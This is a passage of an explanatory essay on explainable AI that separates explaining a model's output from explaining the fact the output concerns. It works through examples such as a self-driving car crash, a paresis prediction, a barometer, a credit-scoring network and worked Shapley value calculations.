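# Explaining how an AI system reached its output and explaining why something is the case

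## Several questions in one "why"

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of AI systems understandable. Most of their methods describe how a system reached an output, by showing which parts of the input mattered or what happened between input and answer. Someone who asks "why?" about an AI decision may want that description, but they may also want to know what made a predicted fact true, what else in the world led to an accident, or what in its training made the system respond as it does. These questions have different answers, and people can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

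An imaginary car accident helps distinguish several of these questions. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, describe a self-driving car on a road with a limit of 20 km/h. Debris covers the camera, and the driving software misreads the speed limit sign as 50 km/h. The car drives at 50 km/h, hits a bump it could not detect, leaves the road and crashes into a wall.

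Philosophers call what is to be explained the *explanandum*. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, made up of an explanandum and whatever explains it. The accident contains at least two explananda: the speed of 50 km/h, which is the software's output, and the crash, which is an event in the world. The bump helps explain the crash but has nothing to do with the speed.

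Jacovi and colleagues sort the causes using categories from psychological research on how people explain behaviour. The *internal representation* is what the system takes to be true of the world, correctly or not. In this case, it is a limit of 50. A *representation cause* is something outside the system's reasoning that changed the outcome by changing that representation, as the debris did. An *external cause* is something in the world that changed the outcome without changing the representation, as the bump did. An *internal explanation* describes the steps and states inside the system that produced its output. Here it would go from the represented limit, through a rule to drive at or below the limit, to the speed of 50. It could be correct at every step and still leave out both the debris and the bump.

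### Changing one thing at a time

We can find out which kind of cause something is by changing it, leaving everything else as it was, and asking whether the representation, the speed and the crash would have been different.

| Change | Represented limit | Speed | Crash? | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (what happened) | 50 | 50 km/h | Yes | |
| A roundabout sign instead of the 20 km/h sign | No longer 50 | Lower, if the software slows for roundabouts | Not if the car is slow enough | Representation cause |
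| No debris on the camera | 20 | 20 km/h | No | Representation cause |
| No bump in the road | 50 | 50 km/h | No | External cause |

Jacovi and colleagues suggest the roundabout sign as the alternative but do not specify how the car would behave at a roundabout, so that row contains "ifs". The last two rows matter more. Removing either the debris or the bump prevents the crash, so an investigator who asked only about the crash could not tell the two apart. They differ earlier in the chain. The car drives at 20 if the debris is removed, but removing only the bump leaves it driving at 50 past a 20 sign, so repairing the road would have prevented this accident without fixing the software's error.

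The same reasoning works as arithmetic. A *structural causal model* is a set of equations that state how each variable depends on its causes. For the car, let *S* be the limit on the sign, *D* the debris (1 if present, 0 if not), *B* the bump, *L* the represented limit, *V* the speed and *C* the crash. A simple version is:

- *L* = *S* if *D* = 0, and *L* = 50 if *D* = 1
- *V* = *L*
- *C* = 1 if *V* = 50 and *B* = 1, and otherwise *C* = 0

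Karimi (2026), in *Position*, describes an intervention as a change from outside that cuts a variable off from its usual causes and fixes its value. With *S* at 20, fixing *D* at 0 gives *L* = 20, *V* = 20 and no crash. Fixing *B* at 0 gives *L* = 50, *V* = 50 and no crash. Fixing *L* at 20 inside the system, with the debris still in place, makes the car drive at 20 and also prevents the crash. The representation is therefore a cause too, linking the dirty camera to the speed. Since the question concerns one particular accident, the other facts of that day have to stay as they were. Karimi calls this a counterfactual query, which involves working out the circumstances from what happened, changing one variable, and computing what would have followed.

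The accuracy of the results depends on the equations. One assumption in the equations is that a car can cross the bump safely at 20 km/h. The example provides some support for this, because the car had driven the same road at 20 km/h with a clean camera the week before without a problem. After a real crash, someone would have to establish that the assumption holds.

Whether a bump is an external cause depends on how it affects the outcome. If the sensors had picked it up and the software had slowed the car, the bump would have acted through the representation and would be the same kind of cause as the sign and the debris. Jacovi and colleagues note that the common explanation methods leave out external causes because those methods deal only with the AI component. Water damage to a robot can change what the robot does, but an analysis of its software alone would not reveal the damage.

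Knowing what a system represented does not reveal what produced that representation, either. In another imaginary case from Jacovi and colleagues, a system classifies a photograph of a cat as showing a carnivore, and an explanation method reports that the system represented whiskers. A reader will probably assume that the system was responding to the cat's whiskers, but it may have been responding to long blades of grass behind the cat. If so, the report is still accurate, but the reader has inferred the wrong cause, and the system will make mistakes on other pictures with grass in them.

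### Two causes the accident leaves out

A car takes part in its own crash, but many AI systems produce outputs about facts in which they had no part, such as whether a patient is ill. A few terms are useful for discussing these systems. A *trained model* is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has adjusted to fit example data. An *input feature* is a variable the model receives, such as a patient's age. A *prediction*, in Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, is the model's output, so it can concern the present as well as the future.

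Lipton's *Making a Difference* uses the example of a man named Smith who has paresis, a disease that untreated syphilis can cause. Suppose that a hospital's model predicts paresis from Smith's records, mainly because they list a drug that doctors often give to such patients. The answer to "Why did the model predict paresis?" is that the records list the drug, while the answer to "Why does Smith have paresis?" is that nobody treated his syphilis. The syphilis is the *cause of the fact*, meaning that it brought about the condition the output describes. The intervention test separates the two explanations. Deleting the drug from the records would change the prediction but not Smith's illness. Treating the syphilis in time would have prevented the paresis, but it would have changed the prediction only if the records had changed too.

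The difference is even clearer when a prediction is wrong. A why-question presupposes that something is true, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of research on explanation in philosophy and the social sciences, treats this presupposition as the explanandum, the thing to be explained. If Smith turns out to be healthy, "Why does Smith have paresis?" has no answer because its presupposition is false, but "Why did the model predict paresis?" has the same answer as before.

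Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that explanation methods by default show how a model processed information, not why the thing it predicted occurs. Even when a method identifies a real cause inside the model, they add, users may mistake it for a cause in the world. They think words like "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage this mistake. That is plausible for a doctor who sees "drug X" at the top of a list headed "reasons for paresis", but experiments are needed to find out how often people make the mistake.

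The wording of a question sometimes shows what it is about. Karimi treats "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the world that generates the data, questions about internal architecture or feature weights as questions about the model, and "How can I change my loan rejection?" as a question about a single decision. Many questions are more ambiguous. For example, "Why are women rejected more often?" could be about the labour market or about the model that screens the applications.

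The accident example also leaves out the *training cause*, meaning something in the data, reward or design choices that made the system respond as it does. Miller imagines a user questioning a program that sorts pictures of insects, spiders and similar animals. The user first asks why a picture is a spider and not a beetle, and the answer is that the animal in it has eight legs. The user then asks how the program knows that spiders have eight legs, and the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training data were labelled "spider". The second question is about the program's history, so more detail about the picture would not answer it.

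Jacovi and colleagues count training data among the representation causes, with some reason, since it too affects what a system represents. But keeping it separate is useful in practice because the two call for different changes. Wiping the camera puts the same software in a different situation, while replacing the training examples and training again produces different software, which may behave differently on every road.

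A *language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots, assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting each next word from the words before it. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives this as the traditional definition. A language model's output can also have several explanations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Adebayo, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs that traces a stretch of generated text to the relevant parts of the input, to concepts that people can understand, and to training data. In the terms used for the car, these are candidates for a representation cause, an internal representation and a training cause, respectively. None of them is the cause of the fact that the model states. For example, if the model writes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the three traces together will not explain why Australians built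 a new capital there.

People also ask "why?" when they want a justification. Jacovi and colleagues set aside "why is this behavior correct?" to concentrate on why the behaviour occurred. Miller makes the same distinction. A justification gives grounds for thinking a decision good and need not describe how it was reached. The speed of 50 km/h has a good explanation but no justification. A doctor could justify the prediction about Smith by pointing to his syphilis, even if the model had no information about syphilis and relied on the drug list.

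### Why this rather than that

Even when it is clear what needs explaining, a crash has more causes than a useful explanation would include, such as the road existing and somebody switching the car on. A contrast usually narrows the choice. People tend to ask why one thing happened *rather than* another, often without stating the alternative, which philosophers call the *foil*. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain that just as well.

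Lipton proposes that the right cause to cite is one that is present in the case where the event happened and has no counterpart in the case where it did not. A drought explains why India had a famine in one year rather than in other years, if the other years had no drought. It does not explain why India had a famine rather than another country that suffered the same drought, but a failure to store food might explain that. Similarly, untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones has paresis only if Jones did not also have untreated syphilis.

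The rule picks out a different cause of the car accident for each contrast:

- Why did the car crash today rather than last week, when it drove the same road safely? The debris, provided that the bump was already there.
- Why did it crash rather than drive on past the wall at 50? The bump.
- Why did it drive at 50 rather than 70? The represented limit, together with the rule to stay within it.

All three answers are true, and each would be useless as a reply to either of the other questions.

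Lipton admits that the rule is too simple, since two real cases seldom differ in just one cause. Two loan applicants will differ in income, age, address and much else, and some of these differences may have opposite effects on the decision. Miller reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber don't accept that every why-question implies a contrast. They make an exception for plain questions of fact, which people ask out of curiosity about how something fits into the world. In their view, contrasts belong to questions about the unexpected. An unwelcome decision by a machine will often be unexpected.

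The contrast can also determine whether the answer lies inside or outside the system. A woman might ask why her bank's loan-assessment model refused her. If she means "rather than approve me", she needs to know which features of her application counted against her. If she means "when it approved me last year", her income may have fallen, or the bank may have retrained the model since then. If the retraining caused the refusal, examining her application won't reveal the cause.

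A why-question that leaves its contrast unstated can therefore be misread. When Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks, he replied that that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but his questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. Besch and Gerstenberg open *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’* with this exchange, then test how people guess which alternative the asker has in mind. They gave 200 participants 15 short scenarios and found that the choice of alternative most closely followed what people thought could have happened instead, once they knew the outcome (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.58 for what they had expected beforehand). Of four language models given the same task, Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human choice in 12 of the 15 scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 10, and two much smaller models in 6 and 5. The models had to reply with a single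 letter, so they might do better with room to reason first. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that, for now, people who ask a chatbot a why-question may need to state the contrast they have in mind.

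## Philosophical arguments for the distinction and against it

Richard Whately, an English logician, listed "why" among the ambiguous terms in his *Elements of Logic*. In the 1831 edition, he says it can ask for a proof, a cause or a purpose. Someone who asks why a prisoner is guilty wants proof, someone who asks why a stone falls wants a cause, and someone who asks why you went to London wants to know your purpose. The prisoner's unhappy childhood might explain the crime, but it would not help a jury decide whether he committed it. With AI systems, questions about purpose are mostly about the designers, such as why they gave a car a rule about speed limits.

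Whately noticed that "because" is ambiguous in the same way. "The ground is wet because it has rained" gives a cause. "It has rained because the ground is wet" gives a proof, since the wet ground causes our knowledge of the rain, not the rain itself. He complained that the ambiguity is hard to escape because the words people use to clear it up are ambiguous too. If a bank's screen reads "high risk because of four missed payments", the missed payments could be the program's evidence, the source of the risk, or both. Often one fact is both a cause and evidence. Heavy rain causes floods and is also a good reason to expect them, so the ambiguity does no harm until someone reasons backwards from a flood to the rain.

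The philosopher of science Carl Hempel made a similar distinction in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965). An *explanation-seeking* question asks why something is so, while an *epistemic* question asks why we should believe it. If a forecaster says a hurricane will turn out into the Atlantic and someone asks why, they probably want the grounds for the forecast. Unlike an explanation-seeking question, an epistemic one doesn't presuppose that the statement is true, because whether to believe it is still in question.

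Hempel thought that the two were connected, because a good explanation also provides grounds for belief. In his view, explaining an event means showing that it was to be expected. In the strictest version, which he calls *deductive-nomological* explanation, general laws and particular facts together entail the statement that the event occurred. He illustrates this with an observation of John Dewey's. When Dewey took glasses out of hot suds and stood them upside down on a plate, soap bubbles grew out from under the rims and then shrank back. The hot glass had warmed the cool air trapped inside, which expanded and then contracted as both cooled. Anyone who had known these facts and the gas laws in advance could have predicted the bubbles.

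### The barometer

The reverse does not hold, because good grounds for believing something may not explain it at all. The standard example is a barometer, which measures air pressure. A sharp fall in its reading is a good reason to expect a storm, but it does not help cause the storm, because a drop in air pressure leads to both.

The example also causes trouble for Hempel's account. Suppose that a storm always follows a sharp fall in the barometer, and that the barometer fell sharply this morning. It follows that there will be a storm. If the generalisation counts as a law, this argument has the form Hempel required, but it doesn't explain the storm. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Hempel's account considers only logical form and mentions no physical connection between the explaining facts and the event. The philosopher Wesley Salmon's rival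 account requires real processes that link them.

Some invented numbers show how far evidence and cause can diverge. Say that air pressure drops on 20 days in every 100. On those days the barometer falls with a probability of 0.95 and a storm comes with a probability of 0.8. On the other days the probabilities are 0.05 and 0.1. Assume also that the barometer and the storm have no connection other than the pressure. Then:

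- *P*(storm) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24
- *P*(storm, given that the barometer falls) = (0.2 × 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.68
- *P*(storm, given that someone pushes the needle down) = 0.24

Seeing the needle fall nearly triples the chance of a storm, but pushing it down makes no difference.

Suppose that a program forecasts storms from the barometer alone. Pushing the needle down would change the forecast but not the weather. "The barometer fell" completely and correctly explains why the program forecast a storm, and the forecast rests on good evidence, but it is the wrong explanation of why there was a storm. The two explanations differ even though the program has no fault to repair. Similarly, in the earlier example of Smith, a model can be right to predict paresis from the drug on his records, although the drug did not make him ill.

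Evidence of this kind stops being good evidence if something breaks its connection with the cause, for example if the barometer jams, or if doctors start giving Smith's drug for a different disease. People who know the cause are more likely to foresee this.

A description of a program's internal steps won't show whether its evidence is also a cause of what it predicts. Suppose, to return to Whately's example of rain and flood, that one program forecasts floods from rainfall and another infers from a river's level whether heavy rain fell upstream. Both might apply the same rule, answering "yes" if the input is above 80. We know from our understanding of rivers, not from the programs, that the rainfall is a cause of what the first program predicts and the river level is an effect of what the second one infers.

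Salmon (1978) warned that failing to separate other why-questions from requests for scientific explanation leads to endless philosophical confusion. He asked his audience to consider what they would still lack if they had the knowledge of Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that can calculate the whole future from the present state of the world and the laws of nature. A similar question arises for any very accurate forecasting system, which could predict every storm correctly without anyone learning from it what produces storms.

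### Reasons, triggers and structures

The word "reason" is ambiguous too, and philosophers who study action usually distinguish three meanings. A *normative reason* counts in favour of doing something. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone actually did it. An *explanatory reason* is whatever explains why they did it. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, quote an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, in which John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. The betrayal is John's motivating reason. John's knowledge of the betrayal is an explanatory reason, because it helps explain the punch, but it isn't what he punches Peter for. Whether the betrayal was a good reason to punch anyone is a separate question. Cappelen and Dever also imagine a government that taxes sugary drinks. Reducing child obesity might be a good reason for the tax, even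 if the government introduced it because its legislators owned shares in bottled-water companies.

The self-driving car fits this scheme only partly. The sign showing 20 was a normative reason to drive at 20. The car's representation of the limit as 50 and the debris on its camera are both explanatory reasons for its speed. If the car had a motivating reason, it was that the limit was 50, which was false. But it is doubtful that software has motivating reasons. Many philosophers take them to be mental states, and Cappelen and Dever point out that this makes the notion hard to apply to AI systems, which presumably have no mental states. An explanation of what produced the speed avoids the problem, because debris can explain a speed without being anybody's reason for it.

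People can also be wrong about their own reasons. Afroogh and colleagues mention someone who says they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting when their handedness decided it, and describe this as a gap between motivating and explanatory reasons. But comfort may have played no part in the choice, in which case it wasn't a motivating reason either, only the reason the person gave.

Fred Dretske, another philosopher, divided causes in a way that suits machines better. A *triggering cause* sets off a response, and a *structuring cause* made the system respond to that trigger in that way. When a room gets cold and the heating comes on, the drop in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever made the thermostat control the heating, such as the wiring an electrician did years ago. Both answer "Why did the heating come on?", but they explain different things. The temperature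 explains why it came on now rather than an hour earlier, and the wiring explains why the cold turned on the heating rather than opening the garage door.

In a trained model, the input triggers the output, and training provides most of the structure. In an example from Cappelen and Dever, Lucie applies for a mortgage online. An imaginary program called SmartCredit gives her a credit score of 550, and the bank turns her down. SmartCredit is a *neural network*, made of layers of simple units. Each unit does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results on through connections, whose strengths are called *weights*. The developers had millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and a computer repeatedly adjusted the weights to bring the network's scores closer to the assessors'. With other training data, the same network might have become a program for guessing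 people's political affiliation. Lucie's application triggered the score of 550, but the old cases are the reason an application like hers gets a score like that.

Neither of these made Lucie a poor risk, if she is one. The cause might be a lost job, or something about the society she lives in, such as low wages across her region. But she may not be a poor risk. The developers trained SmartCredit to agree with the assessors rather than to predict who will repay. If the assessors habitually underrated people who rent their homes, the network would probably do so too. The training history would then explain why Lucie got a low score even though she wasn't a high risk.

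### What explanations of AI systems explain

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez identifies two things that an explanation in machine learning might explain, a single prediction or the whole trained model. Methods for explaining a prediction usually look for the input features that made a difference to it. To explain a whole model *f*, researchers usually build a simpler model *M*, such as a short decision tree, with *M*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*) for the inputs *x*. So the bank could ask why SmartCredit gave Lucie 550, or how its scores depend on income in general. Neither of these covers why Lucie's finances are as they are, since both are about the model.

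Páez mainly criticizes a paper by Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argue that existing theories of scientific explanation, including Hempel's, apply to neural networks however complicated they are. For a network that classifies images, they treat the weights and the rule that the network picks the most probable class as Hempel's laws, and the image's pixel values as the particular facts. The class the network will assign to the image follows from these laws and facts.

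Páez replies that a network's weights are a long list of particular facts, whereas Hempel required laws to be general and explicitly ruled out summaries of a finite number of cases. This seems right as a reading of Hempel. Páez also argues that nobody can check whether such an explanation is true, because many different settings of the weights would fit the training data equally well. This argument is weaker, because a developer who runs a particular network can read its weights from a file, even though the training data don't determine them. The real difficulty is understanding the weights. As Páez says, the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others, so no simple statement connects Lucie's income with her score.

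The outcome of this argument matters little for the distinction between output and fact. Suppose Erasmus and colleagues are right and the deduction works perfectly. Its conclusion is that the network classified the image as a cat. To conclude that the image shows a cat, we would have to add the premise that the network is usually right about cats. We would then have grounds for believing there is a cat in the picture but no explanation of how it got there, just as a barometer reading gives us grounds for expecting a storm but doesn't explain why the storm occurs.

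Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, thinks that two kinds of explanation are too few. Yao also tests for causes by asking what a change would alter, and classifies explanations by what they would enable someone to change. There are four kinds:

- A *diagnostic* explanation identifies what in the model led to a particular output.
- An *expectation* explanation describes how the model behaves in general.
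- An *explication* makes an output understandable to a particular person.
- A *role* explanation places the model in its social setting and deals with whether people should be using it there.

Yao argues that none of these can replace the others. A loan applicant may not understand an accurate diagnosis, and she may find an explication clear even though it is wrong about the model. Similarly, checking that a prescriber is a doctor helps settle whether they should be prescribing, but it won't show why they prescribed the wrong drug.

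Many well-known methods, including those that highlight the important parts of an input, count as diagnostic in this scheme. Yao would prefer people to call them "AI model diagnostics", so that nobody gives them too much authority. Yao compares them to an aeroplane's flight recorder, which preserves the state of the plane just before a crash, though investigators often also have to examine the pilots, the maintenance crews and the operating procedures. The comparison works well for accidents, where the machine takes part in the event, but less well for predictions. None of the four kinds of explanation covers the cause of Smith's illness. Role explanations look outside the model, but at how people use it. Yao's own test would nevertheless put the cause of the illness in a separate category, since no change to the model could have prevented the illness.

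#### A matrix of mistakes

Afroogh and colleagues claim that explanation tools by default explain the model and not the world. They present a four-cell matrix that separates explanations of the model from explanations of the world, and causes from correlations. Smith's case can illustrate all four cells with one added detail. Suppose that patients who take the drug usually stay on ward 7, and that an explanation tool highlights the ward number because it correlates with taking the drug, even though the model ignores it.

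| | Offered as an explanation of the model | Offered as an explanation of the world |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is a cause inside the model | "The model predicted paresis because the records list the drug." Correct | "Smith has paresis because he took the drug." Wrong |
| The feature is only correlated with such a cause | "The model predicted paresis because he was on ward 7." Wrong | "Smith has paresis because he was on ward 7." Wrong |

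Three of the matrix's four cells contain mistakes, and none is for a correct explanation of the world, such as the one citing untreated syphilis. The matrix is therefore more useful as a list of ways to misread an explanation tool than as a classification of explanations. It does separate testing whether a tool is right about the model from testing whether its result also holds for the world.

Afroogh and colleagues give the example of LIME, a popular tool that explains a single output by fitting a simple model to the system's behaviour on similar inputs. If LIME highlights "age" in a loan decision, age might affect people's ability to repay, it might stand in for something else, or the model might be repeating an old bias in the data. LIME's result is consistent with all three. LIME could even highlight a feature that has no correlation with repayment, since a model can use such a feature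 to correct others.

The two tests are easy to confuse, and Afroogh and colleagues seem to confuse them in another of their examples. Researchers used BERT, a language model from Google, to choose scanning protocols for neuroradiology patients. They then applied a feature attribution method, which scores each word of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Removing the words it highlighted made the model perform much worse. But specialists found that many of these words were generic or irrelevant, and that the method had often missed clinically important concepts. Afroogh and colleagues conclude that the method frequently misrepresented the model's actual reasoning. But the drop in performance suggests that the method correctly identified words the model relied on, and that the specialists had found the model relying on the wrong words. A doctor would want to know this, and a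 method that highlighted only medically sensible words would have hidden it.

#### Learning about the world from a model

*Model Explanation versus Model-Induced Explanation* (Lawler and Sullivan, 2020) distinguishes two ways scientists use models to explain the world. In a *model explanation*, the core of what the model states is identical to the core of the explanation. In a *model-induced explanation*, building or using the model was decisive in finding the explanation, but the explanation need not mention the model. The paper is about scientific models in general, not machine learning. Its distinction removes much of the apparent conflict between using models to explain the world and claiming that explanations of a model are not explanations of the world.

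In one of Lawler and Sullivan's examples, some sparrows of a species have pale feathers and others dark ones. A model from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, shows that this variation can be a stable way of marking status, which saves the birds from fighting over resources. The explanation is that the strategy works for the sparrows, and someone could give it without mentioning game theory. In another example, honeybees tend to leave a food source before their honey stomachs are full. The biologists' model assumes an unlimited population, no overlap between generations and constant selection pressure, and hardly any of this is true of real bees. Even so, it led to the explanation that bees maximise their energy efficiency rather than the speed at which they take in energy. Lawler and Sullivan analyse this case and two other standard ones, on fluid flow and rainbows, and conclude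 that all three are model-induced.

A neural network could lead to an explanation in the same way. If nobody knew what caused paresis, researchers might notice a model relying on old records of syphilis, then study patients and find that treating syphilis early prevents paresis. Their explanation would be about an infection, and it would still be true if the hospital deleted the model. Afroogh and colleagues also accept that the features a tool highlights can suggest hypotheses, which then need evidence about what would happen under an intervention.

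Unlike the trained network, however, the game theory model of sparrows starts from stated assumptions about birds competing for resources, which biologists can compare with real birds. Under the philosopher Alisa Bokulich's theory, which Lawler and Sullivan discuss, scientists must be justified in applying a model to the thing they want to explain. With a network, most of that justification has to come from further research on the patients.

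### Does meaning depend on the outside?

All of this assumes that we can describe what goes on inside a system separately from the world around it. Cappelen and Dever deny that we can do this when we want to know a system's reasons. They are *externalists* about *content*, which is what a thought, a sentence or an internal state is about. They hold that content depends partly on connections with the environment and with other people. In a well-known type of example, two people's brains have the same internal organisation, but one person lives surrounded by water and the other by a different clear liquid, so the first has beliefs about water and the second has beliefs about the other liquid. Cappelen and Dever compare content with the value of money. Studying a coin's atoms can't show what makes it valuable, because its value comes from what people do with it.

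Their argument against purely internal explanations has three steps:

1. Reasons have content. "She missed some payments" can be a reason for a low score only because it is about missed payments.
2. The computation inside a system does not settle what its states are about.
3. So an account of the computation alone cannot give the system's reasons.

Lucie's conversation with the bank illustrates the second step. She points to a unit in the middle of the network whose output begins with 13,483 and asks what this number means. The bank replies that it means nothing by itself. She also wants to know what makes 550 a credit score, and learning about the weights doesn't help. Cappelen and Dever think 550 is a credit score because of facts such as the network's training on assessors' scores. They contrast SmartCredit with a short program that tests whether 5009 is prime by trying to divide it by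 every whole number from 2 to 5008. The steps of that program make it clear why its output means that 5009 is prime.

Two networks could have identical weights but different uses. Suppose a bank uses one to produce credit scores, and a clinic uses the other to estimate how likely patients are to abandon a treatment. The 17th number in the input is a count of late payments at the bank and of missed appointments at the clinic. Given the same numbers, both networks produce 550 by the same steps, but the bank's score is based partly on late payments and the clinic's estimate partly on missed appointments. If these are the systems' reasons for their outputs, the systems have different reasons even though nothing inside the networks differs.

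The argument also applies to the car, whose "represented limit" of 50 is a number in a computer's memory. On this view, the number represents a speed limit, rather than a temperature or a house number, partly because of its connection with road signs. The internal representation therefore depends partly on something outside the computer.

#### Mechanism without meaning

The best reply is to accept externalism but point out that a mechanism can be described without saying what its parts mean. Cappelen and Dever's own comparison with money can illustrate this. Laws and people's habits give a coin its value, but a vending machine accepts the coin because of properties such as its weight and diameter, and would also accept a good enough fake. Similarly, setting the number in the car's memory to 20 would slow the car down, whatever makes that number a speed limit. Halving the 17th input would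 have the same effect on the bank's output as on the clinic's. Even if the number gets its meaning from the outside world, every step from the number to the output takes place inside the system.

Cappelen and Dever say that a person's internal state may help determine content, but they object to looking only at computation. Dretske argued that what an internal state indicates about the world can help explain how the state came to have its effects. During SmartCredit's training, some internal number may have risen and fallen with late payments. Since the assessors gave low scores to people who paid late, training would have strengthened the connections from that number to a low score. Dretske's distinction suggests that the link with late payments would then be part of the structuring cause. When Lucie applies, the number affects her score through the weights set during training.

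The drawback of this reply is that a description of the mechanism is of little use to Lucie if it leaves out what the numbers mean. She would learn that 13,483 was multiplied by one weight and added to something else. To tell her that late payments lowered her score, the bank has to say what a number stands for. This is usually easy for the inputs, because the bank knows what it recorded in each position. It is harder for the units between the inputs and the output, which people can misinterpret even when the mechanism is clear. In the earlier example of the cat photograph, researchers could confirm that an internal state led to the answer "carnivore" and still be wrong to call it a representation of whiskers, if it also responds to grass.

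Cappelen and Dever also argue that giving reasons does not require knowledge of internal computation, since people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about their neurons. They are tempted to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant, which would make studying the inside of neural networks the wrong way to make AI explainable. But the person who chose a seat also gave a reason without knowing anything about the brain, and the reason was wrong. People can give reasons that did not affect their decisions, and evidence about the mechanism can help to check whether a stated reason did.

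#### Evidence without meaning

Another way to avoid the problem is to treat outputs purely as evidence, as we do a barometer's readings, without asking what they mean. Cappelen and Dever consider this view using an imaginary program, StopSignDetector, which makes a light blink when it receives a photograph of a stop sign. They doubt the view because, they argue, we know from the program's training only that it responds to some complicated property of the pixels that most of the training photographs of stop signs had and most of the others lacked. New photographs of stop signs may not have that property. Researchers have found that a few pieces of coloured tape on an object, or changes to a photograph too small for people to see, can make image classifiers fail.

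Cappelen and Dever's doubts go too far in one respect. Developers can test a program on photographs they didn't use in training, and if it succeeds, that is evidence that it will work on similar photographs. It is not evidence about signs with tape on them, so Cappelen and Dever are right that reliability has limits which the training data don't reveal. We are in a better position with a barometer because we know how air pressure moves the needle and how it relates to storms. So even if we treat outputs as mere evidence, we still have to study a system's connections with the world. Cappelen and Dever suspect that a satisfactory theory of such evidence would come close to being a theory of content.

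#### Where the boundary lies

Someone could also object that "inside" and "outside" depend on where we draw the line. Cappelen and Dever discuss the thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers that a person's mind can extend beyond the skull, for example into a device the person constantly relies on. Clark and Chalmers accept that whether something is part of a mind may sometimes be indeterminate or depend on the context. The same difficulty arises with machines. If the car's "system" is only its software, the debris is outside it, but if the system includes the camera, a dirty lens is arguably an internal fault.

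Redrawing the line around the system changes only the labels. The interventions on the car have the same results wherever we draw the line, so anyone giving an explanation only has to specify which parts they count as the system.

Externalism implies that we can't learn a system's reasons from its internal workings alone. But the distinction between explaining an output and explaining a fact still holds, because the outside facts that give a state its meaning are usually different from the causes of the fact that the output is about. The bank's way of recording payments helps to make a number inside SmartCredit stand for late payments, but it didn't make Lucie pay late. The bank could establish that this number lowered her score by experimenting on the network. It would need its records and further tests to establish that the number stood for late payments, and it would have to ask Lucie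 to find out why she paid late.

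## Calculations that separate the model from the world

If the bank wants to know how much each item on Lucie's application contributed to her score, it will probably use a feature attribution method. Many of these methods divide the credit for an output by calculating *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way for people who work together to divide what they earn. Researchers have adapted them to trained models in two ways, and small numerical examples of each show how an explanation of an output can differ from an explanation of a fact.

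Suppose that the members of a group join one at a time, and each receives whatever their arrival adds to the group's earnings. The amounts depend on the order of arrival, so a member's Shapley value is their average amount over all possible orders. If *v*(*S*) is what a subgroup *S* would earn, and the whole group has *n* members, then member *i* receives:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

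The sum runs over every subgroup *S* that does not include *i*. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*. This is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, members who always contribute equally get equal shares, a member who never adds anything gets nothing, and a member's share of two jobs combined is the sum of their shares of each.

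For a model, the inputs take the place of the members and the output takes the place of the earnings. The Shapley values then add up to the difference between this output and the average output. But a group can work with a member missing, whereas a model needs a number for every input. To calculate *v*(*S*), we have to fill in the inputs outside *S* with values from other cases and take the average output. Let *f* be the model, *X* its inputs, *x* their actual values in this case and E an average. The two versions are:

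- *Interventional*: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | do(*X_S* = *x_S*)]. We set the inputs in *S* to their actual values and draw the others from the whole data set.
- *Observational*, also called conditional: *v*(*S*) = E[*f*(*X*) | *X_S* = *x_S*]. We draw the other inputs only from cases that have the same values for the inputs in *S*.

The "do" marks an intervention, which breaks the usual connection between the inputs we set and the others. Suppose an applicant is a surgeon and we want to leave out her income. The interventional version replaces it with the incomes of all applicants, including students, while the observational version uses only the incomes of surgeons.

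### Credit for an unused input

Suppose a model outputs its first input, *f* = *x*₁, and does not use its second input, *x*₂. Both inputs follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), their correlation is 0.8, and in this case both equal 1.

| Inputs in *S* | Interventional *v*(*S*) | Observational *v*(*S*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 |
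| *x*₂ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Setting *x*₂ to 1 tells us nothing about *x*₁, whose average stays at 0, but among cases where *x*₂ happens to be 1, the average of *x*₁ is 0.8. With two inputs there are two orders of arrival, so each value is the average of two differences:

- Interventional credit for *x*₁: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = 1
- Interventional credit for *x*₂: ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0
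- Observational credit for *x*₁: ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 0.8) = 0.6
- Observational credit for *x*₂: ½(0.8 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.4

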